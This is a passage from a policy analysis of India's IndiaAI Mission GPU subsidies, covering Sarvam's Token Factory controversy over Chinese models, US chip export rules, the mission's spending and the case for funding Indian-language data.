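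Sridharan and Venkatanarayanan's main example is security. Underground markets now sell prompts and answers taken from companies that run AI models for customers, reportedly for about $1,000 a terabyte. The data can include passwords to software repositories and the internal network addresses of banks. The two ask why hundreds of Indian startups aren't trying to solve this problem.

Cheap GPUs would probably help only a little in creating companies that audit AI providers. These companies need customers who are willing to pay for audits, and the two writers point out that India has no mature security standard for AI providers. A standard that banks had to follow would probably create more auditing companies than a computing subsidy would.

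Their case is stronger for independent research. Sarvam can raise private money for a model, but a university group often can't raise it for an experiment with no commercial use. Doubling the subsidy for researchers, students and fellows would cost only another ₹10 crore, less than 1 per cent of what the model builders have received.

Spreading the subsidy more widely would also not require taking chips away from anyone. Between a fifth and two-fifths of the pool was in use in early 2026, so most small users were not losing out to Sarvam for hardware. Their obstacles were eligibility rules, a committee that met monthly and having to pay the remaining 60 per cent of the cost. MeitY could pay the full cost of small academic projects and approve them automatically, while still funding a few large training runs. If few researchers applied even then, their low share of the subsidy would reflect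 low demand, and the case for spreading it would be weaker.

The mission cannot cheaply give thousands of GPUs to every company that wants to build a large model. It has to choose among them, and how well it chooses matters more than the 83 per cent share. The government could make the mission's choices easier to judge by publishing what each builder promised, how much computing it used and how its model performed on the same tests.

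### The dispute over Chinese models

In November 2026 Sarvam launched Token Factory, which sells businesses access to AI models running on GPUs in India. Customers can choose Sarvam's 105-billion-parameter model or open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The catalogue includes three Chinese models (DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro and Z.ai's GLM 5.3) and Google's Gemma 4, according to Business Standard's *Explained* (2026).

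The launch drew an angry response online because Sarvam had built its reputation, and part of its business, on Indian AI. The timing made it worse, because in the same week Sarvam's other co-founder, Vivek Raghavan, warned that foreign models could turn India into a "digital colony", as Business Standard reported in *Foreign AI models can turn India into a digital colony* (2026). Critics asked whether a company that had taken public money to reduce India's dependence on foreign AI should be selling access to foreign models.

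Sarvam replied that the two businesses are separate and that it used the mission's GPUs to train its own model. The chips for Token Factory "are entirely funded by private money," Raghavan said in an interview for Business Standard's *Sarvam faces backlash for offering Chinese AI models on its platform* (2026). Kumar added that Sarvam needs the revenue from selling access because building models is expensive. The founders also argued that running the models in India keeps Indian customers' data in the country.

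Demand for the service is considerable. Sarvam says it already processes more than 450 billion tokens (small units of text) a day on DeepSeek V4.1 Flash alone. Kumar puts India's total use at a few trillion tokens a day, most of it imported, so Sarvam may already handle a tenth or more of the total.

On 25 November S. Krishnan, the senior civil servant at MeitY, said the ministry saw no misuse of the mission's support. He said that AI companies need a way to earn money, that other startups had approached MeitY with similar services, and that the government itself uses open-weight models to keep data in India (Webindia123, *Sarvam did not misuse IndiaAI Mission support over Chinese model row*, 2026).

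The company's account is plausible. The ₹98.68 crore subsidy equals about 3 per cent of what Sarvam raised from investors in 2026, so the company had plenty of private money for Token Factory. Like any subsidy, it did free some of the company's own cash for other uses. But if the reported rules are right, inference can also qualify for a 40 per cent subsidy, so Sarvam gave up a discount it might have obtained.

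Krishnan's assurance is weaker evidence, because he based it on "what Sarvam has told us" and on users' experience rather than on an audit. The first six-month grant should have ended well before the launch, but the mission is still supporting the trillion-parameter model, so Sarvam may be running subsidised GPUs alongside its private ones. The providers' usage records could show which chips served Token Factory's customers, and MeitY could ask for those records before it pays the next subsidy.

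## Does renting imported chips make India self-reliant in AI?

The government makes a broader version of Sarvam's argument about keeping data in India. It says the portal lets Indian teams train models on chips in Indian data centres, pay in rupees, and keep the models whatever foreign companies do later. At the launch in March 2025, Vaishnaw said India would use the portal to build its own foundation model for a fraction of what other countries had spent. He also hoped Indian GPUs would compete worldwide within three to four years, according to Inc42's *Govt Launches Compute Portal & AIKosha To Supercharge India's AI Ambitions*.

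Sarvam's 105-billion-parameter model is some progress towards the first goal, but the portal's chips are still foreign. At launch it offered products from four American companies, NVIDIA, AMD, Intel and Amazon, and providers have since added accelerators from a fifth, Google.

An Indian-designed GPU could free buyers from NVIDIA, but the US government could still restrict it. *Computational Resource Control*, from the Indian defence research institute IDSA, put India years behind the United States, South Korea and Taiwan in making GPUs, so an Indian designer would probably have to use a factory abroad. American export rules cover advanced chips that foreign factories make with American technology, wherever the chips are going. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes that the US government kept this worldwide reach when it rewrote its rules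 in November 2026.

### The American cap of January 2025

On 13 January 2025, a week before it left office, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which required a licence to export advanced chips anywhere. Exports to India had not needed one before. The rule largely exempted 18 allies, including Japan, Taiwan and the United Kingdom, and all but barred sales to China and other countries under American arms embargoes. India, like most countries, fell between these two groups.

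The rule, whose text is in AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), gave each country in this middle group 790 million units of total processing performance (TPP) for 2025 to 2027. US officials would normally approve licences up to that total and refuse them beyond it. A chip's TPP is its speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in the numbers it works on. An H100 performs about 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, which gives a TPP of 15,840. Each country's cap was therefore equivalent to about 49,900 H100s.

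IDSA pointed out that NVIDIA also advertises twice that speed for the H100, using a technique that skips unnecessary calculations, and that the regulations seemed to call for the highest advertised figure. That would have limited India to 24,950 H100s. But the White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) put the cap at 50,000 GPUs. Its conversions for the exemptions imply the same TPP per chip, so officials evidently meant the higher cap.

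| Route for chips into India | Limit, in H100s | Main condition |
|---|---|---|
| Small orders | About 1,700 per buyer each year | The buyer certifies its total |
| National cap | About 50,000 for 2025–27 | A licence |
| Higher national cap | Up to 100,000 | An agreement between India and the US |
| Approved Indian company | About 40,000 in early 2025, rising to 320,000 in 2027 | American security checks and an agreement between the governments |
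| Approved cloud company from the US or an exempt ally | 7 per cent of its worldwide capacity | American security checks |

Only the second and third routes used up the national allocation. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* confirms that chips for approved companies did not count towards it.

The cap could have been tight, even though it looks large beside the portal's 38,231 GPUs, some of which are much weaker than an H100 and some of which reached India before 2025, when the count began. A B200 has about 2.3 times the TPP of an H100, so Yotta's 8,192 B200s and 8,192 H100s alone could have used more than half of the cap. The cap also covered imports for every other private data centre, bank and university in the country.

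The exemptions would have helped many of the portal's providers. Cyfuture, NxtGen and Jio each list fewer than 1,700 GPUs, so they could probably have imported them as small orders. Yotta could have sought approval as an Indian company, which would have given it an allowance at the start of 2025 larger than the portal's entire pool.

That approval came with American control over how the company used its chips. The company would have had to report its customers to Washington and get permission to train the most advanced closed models, whose parameters are kept private. Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* gives the threshold as 10^26 operations. Sarvam's 4,096 H100s, running for six months at 40 per cent of their top speed, would perform about a quarter of that. Indian developers were still well short of the limit, but India would not be self-reliant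 if it needed foreign permission for its largest training runs.

The cap never took effect. In May 2025 the Trump administration told officials not to enforce the rule and promised a replacement, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*. American export rules are not known to have delayed any order for the portal. The providers that had installed nothing by mid-2025 cited their contract deadline instead.

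### The rules in late 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026, formally removes the Diffusion Rule. It also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where officials fear that buyers will divert them. India is not on that list. It has also been in a US group of trusted partners since 2018, which should spare it the older licence requirement for countries of concern.

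India could lose this position quickly, because the US commerce secretary can add countries to the list after consulting one other senior official. The Commerce Department also says it may impose new licence requirements on countries that tolerate evasion.

Another part of the rule could affect MeitY's plan to let providers sell idle capacity abroad. Exporters need a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre that they know will give Chinese-headquartered companies access to more than 12 million TPP, or about 760 H100s. The requirement also covers data centres that take on such customers after the chips arrive. An Indian provider that rented a large cluster to a Chinese company without a licence could risk its future chip supply. Sarvam's use of Chinese models should not trigger the requirement, since the rule concerns who uses the chips and Sarvam runs those models for its own customers.

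Diplomacy has been moving in India's favour. In June 2026 Jacob Helberg, a senior US State Department official, said India could be a "comprehensive partner" in Pax Silica, an American initiative on technology supply chains (Prokerala, *India a key tech partner, says US official after Pax Silica launch*, 2026). In November India signed the San Francisco Declaration with the US and other partners (Open Magazine, *India Joins US-Led Declaration to Secure AI Supply Chains Amid China Competition*, 2026). It covers critical minerals, chip design and energy networks (Hindustan Times, *San Francisco Declaration*, 2026). Such declarations are rarely binding, and there is no sign that this one guarantees India any chips.

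Indian officials are worried about losing access to foreign models too. "We can't have abrupt cut-offs," Krishnan said of advanced American models in ANI's *US-India AI Technology Approvals and Security Talks* (2026). This risk is the government's strongest argument for the portal. An American company needs only a day to switch off a model it runs for Indian customers, but if the US government stopped chip exports, the GPUs already in Indian data centres would keep working, probably for several years, and Indian companies would keep the models they had trained.

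### How the portal compares with the largest buyers

In August 2026 Yotta was preparing to order 50,000 of NVIDIA's Vera Rubin GPUs and 45,000 GB300s, for delivery between March and June 2027. The combined order is about two and a half times the number of chips in the portal's pool. Business Standard put the cost of the Vera Rubins and their networking at $7.5 billion, or about ₹72,000 crore, seven times the entire IndiaAI Mission's five-year outlay.

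The gap in computing power is even wider, at about tenfold. Business Standard describes a Vera Rubin as 3.5 times better at training than NVIDIA's previous generation, Blackwell, which includes the B200 and GB300. If each Blackwell chip matches 2.3 H100s, Yotta's order equals about 500,000 H100s, while the portal's pool equals perhaps 50,000 at most. These are rough figures based largely on advertised speeds.

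American companies work on an even larger scale. Elon Musk's xAI had about 200,000 GPUs at Colossus, its Memphis site, in 2025, and Amazon plans to add two million across its data centres in 2027 and 2028. A large training run needs its GPUs in one place, so the closest Indian comparison to Colossus is Sarvam's 4,096 H100s, about 2 per cent as many.

The Indian government has also made misleading comparisons. In March 2025 its press office, the PIB, said a facility "equipped with" 18,693 GPUs had nearly nine times the capacity of DeepSeek, the Chinese developer. The comparison seems to be with the roughly 2,000 GPUs that DeepSeek reported using to train one model. India's figure counted GPUs on offer, whether or not they were running. By December the PIB was calling 38,000 GPUs "deployed", although the last known installed total was less than half that.

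The apparent size of a chip order can depend on whether a report counts systems or GPUs. Business Standard's *Data centre firm AM Intelligence orders 9,000 Nvidia Vera Rubin systems* (2026) describes rack-scale systems, while the newspaper's later report on Yotta describes the same order as 9,000 GPUs. NVIDIA's main Vera Rubin rack holds 72 GPUs, so 9,000 racks would cost about $97 billion at Yotta's price per chip. AM Intelligence's entire plan is worth $8 billion, so it almost certainly ordered 9,000 GPUs.

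The portal is still large enough to be useful. DeepSeek trained a strong model on a few thousand chips, and most Indian users need far fewer. But the portal is too small for competing with the largest American developers, and private orders may not give Indian users the extra capacity they need. A US customer has already bought AM Intelligence's first capacity. NVIDIA also has a backlog of several years because of demand from Microsoft, Google and Amazon, so Indian buyers may have to wait even when Washington places no limit on them.

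### What the mission has spent

The mission's yearly budgets have been much smaller than you would expect from its five-year total. The original 2024–25 figure below is from Grover (2025), *AI Mission to Take Off with Fresh Allocation*, and the rest are from Takshashila Institution's *India AI Mission*.

| Financial year, April to March | Original budget, ₹ crore | Later figure, ₹ crore |
|---|---|---|
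| 2024–25 | 552 | 19.24 spent |
| 2025–26 | 2,000 | 800, revised estimate |
| 2026–27 | 1,000 | Not known |

If the mission spends all of this year's budget, it will have used about ₹1,819 crore in three years, or 18 per cent of its outlay. It would then have to spend almost ₹4,300 crore in each of the next two years to use the rest.

The Takshashila Institution says the mission had "disbursed" more than ₹1,100 crore in compute subsidies by the time of the 2026–27 budget. The mission can't have paid out that much, since its actual and estimated spending on all seven pillars came to only ₹819 crore up to March 2026. The larger figure probably counts approved subsidies, which the government pays as users run their jobs. Slow spending may therefore reflect low use of the portal more than reluctance to fund it.

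Outlook Business' *How India's ₹20,000 Crore AI Mission Could Be a Game Changer* reported that the government wanted to nearly double the outlay to ₹20,000 crore. But in September 2025, an official told Business Standard that MeitY was not considering an increase and still had a substantial amount left to spend. The budget figures support the official's claim about unspent money. A separate ₹20,000 crore fund for frontier AI and compute remains unconfirmed. At Yotta's price, that sum would buy about 14,000 Vera Rubins, less than a third of the number Yotta plans to order.

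### Should the next rupee go to data instead?

Sahdev (2026) argues in *Why India's AI mission is funding the wrong half* that the government is subsidising computing, which would get cheaper anyway. Chips improve, software becomes more efficient, and large companies compete to cut costs. Meanwhile, Indian-language data is becoming scarcer as machine-written text fills the web, privacy rules make collection more expensive, and some languages lose their last fluent speakers.

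Sahdev, a physicist at the University of North Carolina, wants to keep the compute subsidy and add money to pay people for recordings of their languages and to digitise court records, university theses and All India Radio's tapes.

His argument about compute confuses the cost of reaching a given level of AI ability with the rent for a GPU. That cost falls quickly, because newer chips do more work and better methods need less computation. The rent depends on supply and demand and can rise, as it did when Amazon raised its H200 price in January 2026. On the portal, the latest bid for a B200 is ₹290.70 an hour, 90 per cent above the ₹153 rate for an H100, but a B200 does about 2.3 times as much work per hour, so each calculation costs about 16 per cent less.

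Waiting therefore makes sense for a team that wants to reproduce last year's results, but it doesn't help a company whose rivals keep training larger models. Sarvam's planned trillion-parameter model has almost ten times as many parameters as its present one, and could easily cost more to train even if each calculation is cheaper.

Sahdev also warns that India is buying chips that will be scrap within about eight years. Under the current scheme, the providers bear that loss. His warning applies more to the proposed five-year advance purchase, because MeitY could still be paying a fixed rate in 2031 for long-outdated chips.

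He is more persuasive about data. The mission set aside 23 times as much for compute as for its datasets platform, and it has room to pay for both. Its 2025–26 budget was cut from ₹2,000 crore to ₹800 crore, a reduction six times the datasets platform's five-year allocation.

More data would not automatically make India more self-reliant, though. Sahdev wants the recordings held publicly, but if anyone can download them, American and Chinese developers can train on them too. The languages' speakers would still get better AI, whoever built it. MeitY could restrict commercial use to developers that meet its conditions, but it would first have to settle what the speakers had agreed to. If it starts recording now with broad consent, while there are still speakers to record, it can take its time over those terms.
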